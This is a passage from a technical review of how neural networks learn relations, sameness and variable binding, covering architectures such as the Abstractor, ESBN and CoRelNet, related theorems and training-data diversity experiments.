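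Queries and keys are usually computed with separate weights, so their inner product can represent relations that depend on order. For example, suppose an item of size x has the query (x, 1) and an item of size y has the key (1, −y). Their inner product is x − y, so sizes 5 and 3 give 2 in one order and −2 in the other. If the queries and keys used the same weights, the inner product would be the same in both orders, so it could not represent "larger than".

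Altabaa and colleagues tested this by assigning a fixed order to 64 random vectors. The networks trained on some pairs, then judged which vector came first in new pairings of the same vectors. The Abstractor learned the order, PrediNet had limited success and an MLP failed completely.

The Abstractor showed its clearest gain in sorting, where networks had to put ten objects from a set of 48 in order. It needed far fewer training sequences than a standard Transformer, even though the Transformer had more adjustable weights (about 470,000 versus 387,000). It also learned much faster than an otherwise identical copy that used ordinary attention, so the gain came from the symbol-retrieving attention. Practice on a similar order sped up the Abstractor's later learning but did not help the Transformer.

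These experiments measured how many examples a network needs, and the test sequences contained familiar objects. In a further test that came closer to using new objects, Altabaa and colleagues trained both networks on 3,000 sequences, then multiplied all the objects by a random matrix. The Abstractor kept more of its accuracy than the other network. They point out that such a matrix roughly preserves inner products between vectors with many dimensions, but this explanation is incomplete. Sorting depends on inner products taken after learned weights have changed each object, and a random matrix need not preserve those.

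In the card game SET, three cards form a set if each of four attributes is either the same on all three or different on all three. The Abstractor learned to recognise sets from fewer examples than PrediNet or an MLP. Its performance came fairly close to that of a network given the correct answer to every same-or-different comparison as 12 bits, one for each attribute and pair of cards. However, the Abstractor's encoder had already learned to identify all four attributes, which made the task easier.

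### Tasks that need features too

A bottleneck can also discard information that a task requires. A network that receives only "different, same, different" can recognise ABA but cannot determine whether the repeated picture was a dog. The ESBN avoids this difficulty because it only has to give the number of the correct option. The difficulty does arise in solving 5z + 2 = 9, because the answer depends on which numbers appear as well as on how they relate.

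Altabaa and colleagues call such tasks partially relational and include language understanding among them. For mathematics problems, they kept a Transformer's encoder, added an Abstractor, and let the decoder draw on both. This network learned faster than a standard Transformer of similar size on all five kinds of problem they tried. The best version chose symbols partly by an item's features, which loosens the bottleneck.

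Human reasoning is not purely relational either, since people often reason differently about the same structure when its content changes. Webb and colleagues therefore suggest a graded bottleneck that controls how much information about features gets through.

The *Dual Attention Transformer* mixes the two kinds of information in every layer. Altabaa and Lafferty (2024), in *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures*, gave it ordinary attention heads, which retrieve features, and relational heads, which retrieve

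Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> (r(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) W<sub>r</sub> + s<sub>j</sub> W<sub>s</sub>)

Here r is a list of inner products that compare the two items in several respects, s<sub>j</sub> is the symbol for item j, and W<sub>r</sub> and W<sub>s</sub> are learned weights. In the Abstractor, one set of weights both selects an item and expresses its relation to the current one. The relational heads do these two things separately. For instance, a head could always select the first syllable and then retrieve "match" in *wo fe wo* and "no match" in *wo fe fe*. In a sentence, a head might select words by grammar and compare them by meaning.

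Because every layer includes ordinary attention heads, features reach all later processing. The design therefore no longer guarantees that relations stay separate from features, and the network can again fit its training examples item by item. Altabaa and Lafferty did not repeat the test with five training images, so their results concern efficiency on varied tasks more than generalization to new items.

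Altabaa and Lafferty's network needed fewer training images than a standard Transformer on PrediNet's grid puzzles, especially for judging whether two rows follow the same pattern. A version with only relational heads did slightly better than the mixed one, so the mixed design lost little on tasks that need no features. The test images were new, but Altabaa and Lafferty do not describe the shapes in them as new.

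On linear equations, the four-layer version got 73.1% of the characters in its answers right, compared with 53.2% for a somewhat larger Transformer. Much of that gap arose because the Transformer got worse with more layers. With two layers, the Transformer scored 64.0% and the new design 66.5%. Gains on the other mathematics problems were mostly a few points or less. In image recognition, the design scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 86.4% for a comparable Transformer.

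Altabaa and Lafferty also trained language models on 10 billion tokens of text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. At about 350 million weights, the Dual Attention Transformer reached 16.09 and the standard Transformer 16.94, a difference of 5%. The difference shrank to 2.3% at about 750 million weights and 1.5% at 1.3 billion. The Dual Attention Transformer also ran more slowly, because it lacked the optimized software that exists for ordinary attention.

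## The view that ordinary networks learn variables from varied data

Networks find it harder to memorise training examples as the examples become more varied. With enough different items in enough combinations, a general rule may be the easiest thing for a network to learn. If so, ordinary networks can learn variables from suitable data and don't need a special module for them. This would weaken the case for a relational bottleneck, which rests on the worry that a network with access to features will use them to memorise its training examples.

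### Sameness among random vectors

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues returned to the kinds of network Marcus had criticised in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020). They accepted that networks with a separate input unit for each item, or for each on-off property, cannot learn about units that are always 0 in training. But they attributed this failure to how the items were represented rather than to the networks, so they represented items as random vectors instead.

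Suppose *ga* is (1, 0, 0), *ni* is (0, 1, 0) and a new syllable, *wo*, is (0, 0, 1). Training on *ga* and *ni* doesn't change the weights from the third unit, the only one that *wo* activates. With random vectors, *ga* might be (0.4, −0.9, 0.2), *ni* (−0.7, 0.3, 0.8) and *wo* (0.5, 0.6, −0.3). Each syllable now activates every unit, so training on *ga* and *ni* changes all the weights that process *wo*.

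The team then tested networks on three tasks, using only vectors that had not occurred in training. The first was to judge whether two items were the same or different. In the second, an LSTM trained on ABA sequences received a new item and had to produce any different item, then repeat the first. The third was hierarchical equality, in which the network saw two pairs and judged whether they showed the same relation, as in relational match-to-sample.

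| Task | Network | Training examples | Result on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | One hidden layer | More than 1,000 | Near perfect |
| ABA sequences | LSTM | Tens of thousands, repeating 380 sequences | High accuracy |
| Hierarchical equality | One hidden layer | Nearly 100,000 | Solved |
| Hierarchical equality | Two hidden layers | More than 20,000 | Solved |
| Hierarchical equality | Same/different network, used three times | None on this task | Above chance |
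| Hierarchical equality | The same, with further training | Under 2,000 on this task | Near perfect |

The ABA network also needed a change to its output. An ordinary output layer has one unit per item, and training would never have taught it to switch on the unit for a new item, a problem Marcus attributes to output independence. Geiger and colleagues had the network output a vector instead, and took the nearest item in a list of old and new items as its answer. As in Plate's systems, someone has to put the new item on the list. The network also never had to choose between rules, because all its training sequences followed ABA.

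In the last two rows of the table, one copy of the trained same/different network classifies the first pair, another classifies the second, and a third compares their outputs. This works without further training, which is surprising because the third copy receives internal activations instead of items. But Geiger and colleagues arranged the copies by hand, so the network did not have to learn the structure of the problem.

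They also proved that no network of this kind can judge sameness correctly for every possible pair. Its output changes smoothly with its input, so if it classes 3 and 3 as the same, it must also class 3 and some number slightly above 3 as the same. For any finite set of items, however, some choice of weights gets every pair right. The limit matters little in practice, because people cannot detect arbitrarily small differences either.

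### How few items are enough

The same/different network never saw the same pair twice in training, so its success does not show how many different items a network needs. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained MLPs with one hidden layer on a fixed number of random vectors and tested them on new vectors.

The number of vectors needed depended on *learning richness*, which is how much training changes the responses of the hidden units. Researchers can control richness by scaling the network's output and learning rate. In the richest setting, five vectors were enough for nearly perfect accuracy; Tong and Pehlevan estimate about 97% with five and 75% with two. When the hidden units' responses barely changed, the network needed many more vectors, and the number grew with the length of the vectors.

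The weights of the richest networks show how they solve the task. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for the first item and another for the second, and training makes the two sets either nearly equal or nearly opposite. A unit with opposite weights computes a difference, so it outputs 0 for any two identical items, including new ones. These units count towards "different", and units with equal weights count towards "same". The units with opposite weights have more influence on the output, so the network usually answers "different" unless the items match. Training therefore produces a solution close to the check for equal numbers that uses weights of 1 and −1.

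This agrees fairly well with the experiments of Webb and colleagues, in which the Relation Network also needed only five training images to master same/different. On that task, the ESBN outperformed it only when training used two images.

### Following a chain of assignments

A network can compare two items without binding either to a variable. Computer programs make a better test of binding, because a letter can stand for one number in one program and another in the next. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a Transformer on programs like this one, but longer:

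- m = 7
- c = 4
- r = m
- k = c
- t = r
- What is t?

The answer is 7, three steps back from t. The lines about c and k are distractors. The real programs had 16 assignments, used the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9, and required up to four steps. Some distractors branched off the chain that led to the answer. The Transformer had 12 layers and trained on 450,000 programs.

The network learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network began answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works, since long chains tend to start near the top. After a long plateau, accuracy rose sharply again and eventually passed 99.9% on new programs.

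Wu and colleagues used *causal interventions* to find out how the final network does it, changing an internal activation and checking whether the output changed as a hypothesis predicted. They ran each program twice, the second time with a different starting number, such as m = 2, and copied one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 7 to 2, that activation carried the number.

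In the middle layers, attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, copy the number along the chain. In the example, it would pass from the 7 to the m in "r = m", then to the r in "t = r", and then to the t in the question. One head takes part in both the second and third steps, so the network does not learn each step entirely separately. In four-step programs, however, the interventions could trace the number only as far as the second link.

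Wu and colleagues also found separate codes for variables and values. Ten directions in the network's activations identified the number, and another 26 identified the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the name directions. Training had produced both parts of Webb and colleagues' definition of variable binding, which are indirection and this kind of separation.

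The network still usually used its early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, copying the answer straight to the end instead of following the chain. This shortcut failed when programs had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. When the answer was further down, the network stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines and on chains of up to 13 steps. Its overall score therefore combines the results of a fairly general procedure with those of a shortcut that depends on program length.

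*Syntax vs. Semantics* offers an explanation for why networks learn binding late and suddenly. Early in training, frequent surface patterns account for most of the weight changes and mask the weaker signal from links between variables. A small network learned these links sooner when the researchers blocked the training signal from symbols such as "=" and ";". This explanation only loosely fits the long plateau in Wu and colleagues' experiment, because the shortcut there involved line position, not punctuation.

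All 26 letters and ten digits occurred in training. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues withheld 10% of the letter-number combinations from training, and the network did just as well. It could therefore bind a familiar letter to a familiar number in a new combination, but the tests included no unfamiliar letters or numbers.

### Adding variables together

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) tested whether a network can use a variable's value in a calculation. Their two-layer Transformer solves problems such as "c = 1, f = 50, f + 19 = ?". The arithmetic is modulo 59 (counting restarts at 0 after 58), so the answer is 10.

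The first layer attaches each variable's name to the number assigned to it. The second layer uses the name in the sum to retrieve that number, and an MLP then adds the numbers. The MLP receives almost the same vector whether the problem gives 50 directly or through a variable f, so the network has one addition procedure for both numbers and variables. When Exoo and colleagues ran the addition part alone on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, it was right 99.94% of the time.

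They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form. If 50 + 19 was withheld, so was f + 19 whenever f was 50. They also barred some variables from the first place in a sum and others from the second. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld pairs and 99.6% on the withheld positions. As in the previous study, every variable and number occurred somewhere in training.

The network took longer to learn the withheld positions. It began solving most sums with variables at around step 5,400, but at step 14,500 it still failed completely on two-variable sums with one particular variable in a withheld position. For about 9,000 steps it had the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of networks, handling some variables in that position but not another. Further training closed the gap by step 16,000 without any change to the design.

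### Swapping the codes for A and B

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, varied the training data directly to see when a network develops codes for variables. (Webb also led the work on the ESBN.) Each of their problems, or prompts, gives one complete example of a rule and the first two items of another:

- *ga ni ga, wo fe ?* follows ABA, so the answer is *wo*.
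- *ga ni ni, wo fe ?* follows ABB, so the answer is *fe*.

The last two items are the same in both problems, so the network has to infer the rule from the example. Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens, the units of text a language model reads. Most of the networks they trained had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

In a trained Transformer, three attention heads in an early layer link the third token to the earlier token that matches it. Their output indicates whether the repeated token was in position A or B, almost regardless of the token itself. Later layers use this to select the first or second token of the incomplete example.

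The *flip rate* measures how consistent the code for the rule is. Li and Webb recorded the activations at the third token for 1,000 ABA prompts and averaged them, then did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens. To turn a new ABA prompt into ABB internally, they changed the activation at that position in every layer:

new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB prompts they did the reverse. The tokens stayed the same. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts where the network then gives the other rule's answer, such as *fe* instead of *wo* in the first example above.

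A high flip rate means that the same internal change works whichever tokens fill the roles, so the network must represent the rule in much the same way for all of them. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network might represent the rule consistently but in a form that adding an average does not change.

### What variety in the data changed

Li and Webb varied four aspects of the training data:

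| What varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens limited to one role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

We can learn little about codes for variables from the first row, because the networks with few training prompts could not solve new problems. The second row is more informative, because the network with 100 tokens did solve new problems, yet its flip rate was only 5%. Li and Webb suggest that it was relying on simple statistics. But the statistics of single tokens cannot have been enough, since each token was equally likely to be A or B. The network might instead have learned a separate match for each of the 100 tokens.

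Limited variety delays a general code but does not prevent it. Li and Webb measured the flip rates above when a network first reached 95% accuracy. In networks with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply much later in training. The length of the delay depends partly on the network's size. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network already had a flip rate of 96% when it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network, perhaps because a small network has no room for a token-by-token solution.

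In the third row, which used 100 tokens, either the number of rules or the length of the patterns could explain the rise, because both changed. The two rules were the three-token patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were five-token patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC.

The last row concerns tokens that appeared in training only as A or only as B. When this was true of every token, a network could tell the roles apart without comparing tokens. Li and Webb then swapped the roles in the test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if every token had appeared in only one role in training, though they were nearly perfect on ordinary problems. Networks with larger vocabularies passed at every level of bias. They could use a token as B after seeing it only as A, which is a new pairing of role and filler.

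Networks with 100 tokens and two rules had a flip rate of about 98% in the role experiment's training curves when there was no role bias, but 5% in the vocabulary experiment. This discrepancy is unexplained. The role experiment used 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million, and the rates may also come from different points in training. The flip rate may well fall as role bias increases, but the individual percentages depend on details other than variety.

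Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a second task, in which the correct answer to a prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The intervention in this task swaps the internal codes for the first and second pair. The flip rate was 23% with five tokens and at or near its maximum with larger vocabularies. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% when every token kept to one role.

Variety also matters in tasks closer to ordinary language. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) re-examines a finding that Transformers do worse on new sentence structures than on new uses of words. It attributes most of the difference to the training data, which contained less variety in structures than in words.

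### Removing parts of the Transformer

To test whether the Transformer's design matters, Li and Webb removed features that might help with variables. A version with separate MLP weights for each position and a version that used the same vector as query, key and attention value both reached a flip rate of 100%. A third version, which replaced the inner product in attention with a small MLP, reached about 90%. An MLP without any attention reached 100% in all five runs, but took about twice as many training steps as the Transformer to solve the task.

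Li and Webb conclude that codes for variables arise mainly from variety in the data rather than from architecture. Their results show that attention is unnecessary for this task. But all these networks, including the MLP, used one table of embeddings for every position and for the output. A token therefore had the same embedding whether it was the first item, the third or the answer, which makes matching and copying easier. Marcus's networks, by contrast, had to learn the link between an input and its corresponding output separately for each feature. None of Li and Webb's experiments removed the shared table.

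The MLP's flip rate is also not quite comparable with the Transformer's. In a Transformer, the intervention changes the activations at one token. The MLP mixes all positions together, so Li and Webb had to change its whole internal state. How the MLP represents the rule remains unknown.

Researchers have found that large language models use three kinds of attention head to follow such rules. Even the standard Transformer developed only the first kind, which identifies the roles in the example. Li and Webb suspect that the other two require training on more varied rules.

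### What this leaves of Marcus's argument

The networks that learned assignments, sums and ABA rules were each tested only on letters, numbers or tokens from the fixed set used in training. The tests introduced new problems, new pairs of numbers, or familiar items in unfamiliar roles. Marcus's proof does not cover these cases, because it concerns features that never occur in training.

One of Li and Webb's experiments may have accidentally tested networks on tokens they had not seen in training. With 200 training prompts and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, at most 800 different tokens can have occurred in training. If the test prompts drew on the whole vocabulary, most of their tokens were new. The networks failed, but 200 prompts may have been too few to learn the rule for any tokens.

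The tests by Geiger and colleagues and by Tong and Pehlevan provide stronger evidence because they used only items withheld from training. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) adds evidence that variety helps with new items. Its networks received several labelled vectors and had to label another vector from the same cluster as one of them. MLPs and Transformers memorised the labels when trained on few clusters, but when trained on many they learned to read the label from the examples provided, which worked even for entirely new clusters.

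In all these withheld-item tests, the items were vectors that used the same units as the training items. A new token in a language model is different, because the model learns how to use a token's embedding only from text that contains it, and learns not to produce tokens that never occur. Language models mostly get around Marcus's proof, without refuting it, by splitting an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, so "blicket" becomes a new sequence of known tokens.

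The evidence is less favorable to Marcus's broader claim that variables and operations on them must be part of the original design. Wu and colleagues' Transformer learned separate codes for variables and values and a procedure for following a chain of assignments, though it started with neither. Marcus could reply that it had learned to implement a symbolic procedure. By his definition, that requires its intermediate states to match the procedure's, and the interventions provide some evidence that they do. Geiger and colleagues consider whether to call such networks symbolic mostly a matter of terminology.

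The amount of training that networks need is harder for this view to explain. The infants in Marcus's experiment needed only about two minutes of listening, whereas the ABA network of Geiger and colleagues needed tens of thousands of examples. But the infants already had seven months of experience, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that this experience, together with evolution, may have helped them as earlier training on same/different helped the hierarchical network. That training reduced the number of examples the network needed from more than 20,000 to under 2,000.

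## Is sameness learned, or supplied by the design?

The plain MLPs of the previous section learned through training to compare two new images and judge whether they were the same. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) has a comparison built into its design, because it takes the inner product of each new embedding with every stored one. If that operation already separates same from different, the ESBN's perfect score after two training images is weaker evidence of learning than it looks.

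### A table of similarities and nothing else

Kerg and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*, simplified the ESBN to see which parts mattered. Their Compositional Relational Network, or CoRelNet, has no memory, keys or recurrent controller. An encoder turns each image into an embedding, and the network takes the inner product of every pair of embeddings, including each embedding with itself. It then applies a softmax to each row of the resulting table and passes only this table to an MLP, which gives the answer.

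Suppose each image scores 2 with itself and 0 with any other. The sequence & % & then gives this table:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Image 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Image 3 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

Any other ABA sequence with the same scores gives the same nine numbers. Webb and colleagues point out in their 2023 review that the ESBN does something similar one row at a time.

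Kerg and colleagues compared the two designs on PrediNet's grid puzzles, again withholding the hexominoes and striped squares from training. CoRelNet beat the ESBN in all twelve tests. It scored 97.7% at judging whether two rows of hexominoes follow the same pattern, compared with 81.1% for the ESBN and 50.3%, which is chance, for a Transformer. CoRelNet also generalized to some new patterns. In a four-image version of the identity-rules task, training rows contained at most two different images, while test rows contained exactly three, all new. CoRelNet was still nearly perfect, although its accuracy dropped when training also left out both ABAA and ABAB.

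The memory and the keys were therefore not needed for these tasks. Kerg and colleagues then changed other parts to find out what was needed. Giving the MLP the embeddings as well as the similarities lowered accuracy on new images. Freezing the encoder at its random starting weights made little difference, as it had for the ESBN.

Replacing the inner product with an asymmetric one seriously hurt performance. The asymmetric version transforms the two embeddings with separately learned weights, W₁ and W₂, before taking their inner product. This product could still serve as a test of sameness if W₁ and W₂ became equal and preserved all the information in the embeddings, but training did not find this solution.

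A small example suggests why. The two sets of weights amount to a grid M, and the score of x with y is the sum of x<sub>i</sub>M<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub> over all i and j. Let the two training images be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Training can set M₁₁ and M₂₂ to 1, so that each image matches itself, but no example involves M₃₃. If M₃₃ starts near 0, a new image (0, 0, 1) will score near 0 with itself. The last binary digit in Marcus's example poses the same problem. The ordinary inner product avoids it by fixing every diagonal entry of M at 1 before training starts.

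### Do identical items always score highest?

Kerg and colleagues say the symmetric product has an advantage because it "always scores identical objects higher than different objects". This is guaranteed only for embeddings of equal length. For example, (1, 0) scores 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 0).

CoRelNet can get round this because its table also contains each image's score with itself. For any two vectors a and b,

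a·a + b·b − 2(a·b)

is the squared distance between them, which is 0 only if they are identical. With two images, the table after softmax is four entries of 0.5 if the embeddings are identical, and otherwise at least one row is uneven. For (1, 0) and (2, 0), the rows are (0.27, 0.73) and (0.12, 0.88). The MLP only has to recognise a table of halves, and every identical pair produces that table, including pairs of images it has never met.

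Both uneven rows favour the longer vector, so the table also contains information about the items themselves. This may be how CoRelNet scored 99.2% on the task of judging whether the darker of two objects is on the left. A pure measure of similarity could not show which object is darker. The ESBN, which compares an image only with earlier ones and not with itself, scored 49.9%.

### What normalization does to a pair of images

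Both designs also include a step between the encoder and the comparison. Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, introduced it as *temporal context normalization*. It takes each entry of the embeddings in turn and rescales it across the images of one problem:

new value = γ × (old value − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The mean and variance of that entry are computed over the images in the problem. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The scale γ starts at 1 and the shift β at 0, and training adjusts both.

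Normalization is meant to preserve relations between the images, such as which is larger, and discard absolute levels. In one test, networks trained on analogies between small, dim squares in one corner of the image and then had to solve analogies between large, bright squares in the opposite corner. They scored 61.6% with normalization and 16.7% without it, where guessing among the seven options gives 14.3%.

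When a problem has only two images, the step does more than this. Suppose an entry is 0.7 for one image and 0.3 for the other. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the new values are 1 and −1. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 also become 1 and −1. If the two values are equal, both become 0. In general, if d is half the difference between the two values, they become

±d / √(d² + ε)

The constant ε matters only when the encoder barely distinguishes the images. If ε is 0.00000001, d = 0.01 gives ±0.99995 and d = 0.0001 gives ±0.71. The learned scale γ and shift β do not remove the effect. Equal values both become β, while unequal values become about β + γ and β − γ, which stay distinct unless γ shrinks to 0.

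At the starting values of γ and β, every pair of identical images becomes a pair of all-zero vectors. Two different images become opposite patterns of 1 and −1, with a 0 wherever they agree. The inner product is 0 for identical images and −n for different ones, where n is the number of entries on which they differ. The ESBN converts this score into a confidence, which at the start of training is 0.5 for identical images and close to 0 for different ones. The confidence therefore distinguishes same from different before the network has learned anything, for any two images that the encoder tells apart. Training has to link the higher confidence to the answer "same".

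This applies to relational match-to-sample too, because Webb and colleagues normalized the source pair and each target pair separately, which turns each pair of identical images into zeros. Choosing which images to normalize together requires knowledge of the task, and the choice affects accuracy. In the analogy experiments, each candidate analogy had four images. When the researchers normalized in groups of five, which mixed images from two problems, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 55.3% even on the kinds of object used in training.

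The rival networks received the same normalized embeddings, but most of them still did badly after training on two images. The LSTM scored 54.8%. If it had learned its four training problems, it must have got every new "same" pair right, because these pairs gave it exactly the input it had learned to classify as "same". All its errors must then have been on different pairs, and its score implies that it got only about 10% of those right. The two training images produced just one pattern of 1s and −1s and its mirror image, so the LSTM could misclassify a new pattern. The ESBN reduces every such pattern to a single number, so its design adds insensitivity to *how* two images differ on this task.

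### Removing the normalization

Webb and colleagues also trained their networks without normalization. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new images after training on five images, with and without normalization.

| Network | Same/different (%) | Match-to-sample (%) | Distribution-of-three (%) | Identity rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 → 49.8 | 95.0 → 51.0 | 99.7 → 62.0 | 99.2 → 95.2 |
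| Transformer | 100.0 → 73.7 | 79.8 → 49.9 | 32.1 → 28.0 | 67.1 → 38.6 |
| Relation Network | 99.9 → 50.5 | 79.6 → 50.0 | 26.5 → 25.2 | 41.4 → 25.4 |

The Relation Network needed normalization to learn same/different from five images. Without it, the network scored 98.5% after training on 50 images but only 53.2% after training on 15.

The ESBN fell to 50% on same/different because training did not converge. It also scored 50% when no images were withheld, so the fall was not a failure to generalize. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or other settings might have helped. A plausible cause is that their encoder never outputs negative numbers. Without normalization, no pair of images can have a negative score, so the confidence starts at 0.5 or above for every pair, and large scores push it close to 1 whether or not the images match.

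The ESBN's best evidence is its 95.2% on identity rules. That task only requires finding the best match among several images, so the size of the match scores matters less. Without normalization to mark identical images, the ESBN still applied the rules ABA, ABB and AAA to 95 characters it had not seen in training. It compared images with a built-in inner product, but it had to learn what to do with the matches.

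### Same in which respect?

In all these tasks, "same" means identical in every pixel, so an encoder with random weights is good enough, because it only has to give different images different embeddings. Kerg and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding background colours, so that the network had to judge the shapes and ignore the colours. The random encoder then did poorly, because two identical characters on different backgrounds are different images, and an inner product does not make them match. Trained encoders did better but also struggled to ignore colour on new shapes, and often needed a strong penalty on the size of their outputs.

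CoRelNet did much better when the colours were shown as separate images between the shapes. After training on two shapes, it was close to perfect on the other 98, while the ESBN and the Transformer got worse as more shapes were withheld. The colours were the same in training and test. The MLP could learn to ignore the parts of the table that involve colours, so the encoder did not have to filter them out.

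In another grid puzzle, the task is to classify two objects as matching in both colour and shape, in colour only, in shape only or in neither. On hexominoes, CoRelNet scored 47.2%, the Relation Network 77.5% and the Transformer 89.1%. If the four answers are equally common, CoRelNet did about as well as a network that could tell only whether two objects were identical and guessed among the other three answers when they were not, which would score 50%.

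In principle, one number per pair could show whether the pair matches in both colour and shape, colour only, shape only, or neither. If a colour match added 2 to the score and a shape match added 1, these four cases would score 3, 2, 1 and 0. But the encoder would have to learn an embedding that works this way for new shapes, and it evidently did not. In their review, Webb and colleagues accept that the ESBN and CoRelNet, as proposed, handle relations along only one feature dimension. Computing several inner products per pair, as the Abstractor does, would remove that limit.

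### Theorems about unseen symbols

These experiments leave open whether a network without a built-in test of sameness could learn one from enough data. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) that the answer depends on the architecture. Their tasks consist of templates with placeholders, such as αα with the label +1 and αβ with the label −1. The network trains on templates filled with some tokens and is tested on templates filled with tokens that never occurred in training.

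The theorem shows that MLPs cannot learn to judge sameness for unseen tokens if the input has a separate unit for each token in each position. If C and D are two unseen tokens, nothing in training distinguishes the unit for "C in second place" from the unit for "D in second place", so the network's output, averaged over the random starting weights, must be the same for CC as for CD. The correct answers are +1 and −1, so the expected squared error on at least one of the two strings is 1 or more, which is no better than always answering 0. More data, more training and more layers do not help. This extends Marcus's argument about copying to judgements of sameness.

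For Transformers the result is positive. With probability at least 1 − δ − e<sup>−cn</sup>, the error on a string of unseen tokens is at most

C√(log(1/δ) / n) + C√(1/ρ)

where n is the number of training examples and c and C are constants that depend on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one token fills a placeholder in an example. If αβ draws its two tokens evenly from 1,000, each token appears with probability 0.002 and ρ is 500. Halving the second term takes four times as many tokens. The theorem covers an idealised one-layer Transformer of unlimited width in which only the final layer trains. Because it leaves C unspecified, it does not say how much data a real network needs.

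The difference between the architectures comes from attention, which takes inner products between the tokens of a string. If each token has its own unit, the string CC gives a two-by-two table of 1s, and CD gives 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each pattern gives the same table whichever tokens are used, and CoRelNet computes these tables before softmax. In the theorem, the attention weights stay random and only the final layer learns to use the information. The architecture therefore supplies the comparison here too, though in a less convenient form, so the proof does not show a network learning to compare from nothing.

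Boix-Adserà and colleagues then added one trainable number, a, to every diagonal entry of the matrix that each attention head uses to score pairs of tokens. In the asymmetric product example, this would give the new image a score of about a with itself. The change cut the training data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found evidence that ordinary training can produce the same thing. Some attention heads of GPT-2 already had strong diagonals after training on text. The pretrained model also learned to tell ABA from ABB better than a copy that started from random weights, and they suggest the diagonals as a possible reason. The GPT-2 result casts doubt on the general claim, which Kerg and colleagues drew from their asymmetric version, that designers need to build the symmetry in. The claim may still be true for a network that sees five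 images.

Variety in the training data helps, but a single measure of diversity does not fully predict success. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, extended the analysis to classification and showed that success also depends on which training examples share tokens. Two training sets can use every token equally often and still differ in how well a network generalizes from them, for instance because in one set the shared tokens are concentrated in a few examples.

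Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs, trained on five random vectors, could judge sameness among new ones. This seems to contradict the theorem about MLPs, but the difference is explained by the inputs. Using random vectors is equivalent to giving each token its own unit and then passing it through a fixed embedding table shared by both positions. The proof relies on swapping C and D in the second position but not the first, which a shared table rules out because it gives C the same code in both positions. An MLP can therefore learn to compare items with very little built in, as long as each item has the same code in every position.

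### Different items that become the same

A comparison also needs different items to have different embeddings, and training can destroy this. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained Transformers on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. B?" and tested them with variable names that had never occurred in training. They found that the output vectors of unused tokens drift together until they are almost identical. For training by gradient descent, they proved that each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

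1 − λη + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, r is the maximum length of the activations that feed the output layer, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on the training examples. A model that fits its data well gives unused tokens almost no probability. Once p is below λ/r², the distance shrinks with every step.

Many language models use the same vectors for input and output. In such a model, two new variables also have nearly identical input vectors, so comparing them by inner product will give a match. Lazić and colleagues found these nearly identical vectors in Google's Gemma 3 models, which reserve 99 unused tokens.

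Boix-Adserà and colleagues had proved that Transformers with long embeddings fail to copy an unseen token to the output, and had proposed adding one parameter per attention head to fix this. Lazić and colleagues report that this fix is not enough by itself when a problem contains several unseen variables. Their networks succeeded with a combination of an attention head that copies input embeddings directly, more varied training data, and embeddings that were either frozen or periodically reset.

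### What is left to learn

Supporters of the relational bottleneck acknowledge that the design contributes something. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner that goes beyond its examples needs an *inductive bias*, a preference for some rules over others. In their review, Webb and colleagues present the bottleneck as a bias towards relations in general. The designers do not list the relations or symbols in advance, and training determines which features the encoder extracts before the inner product compares them.

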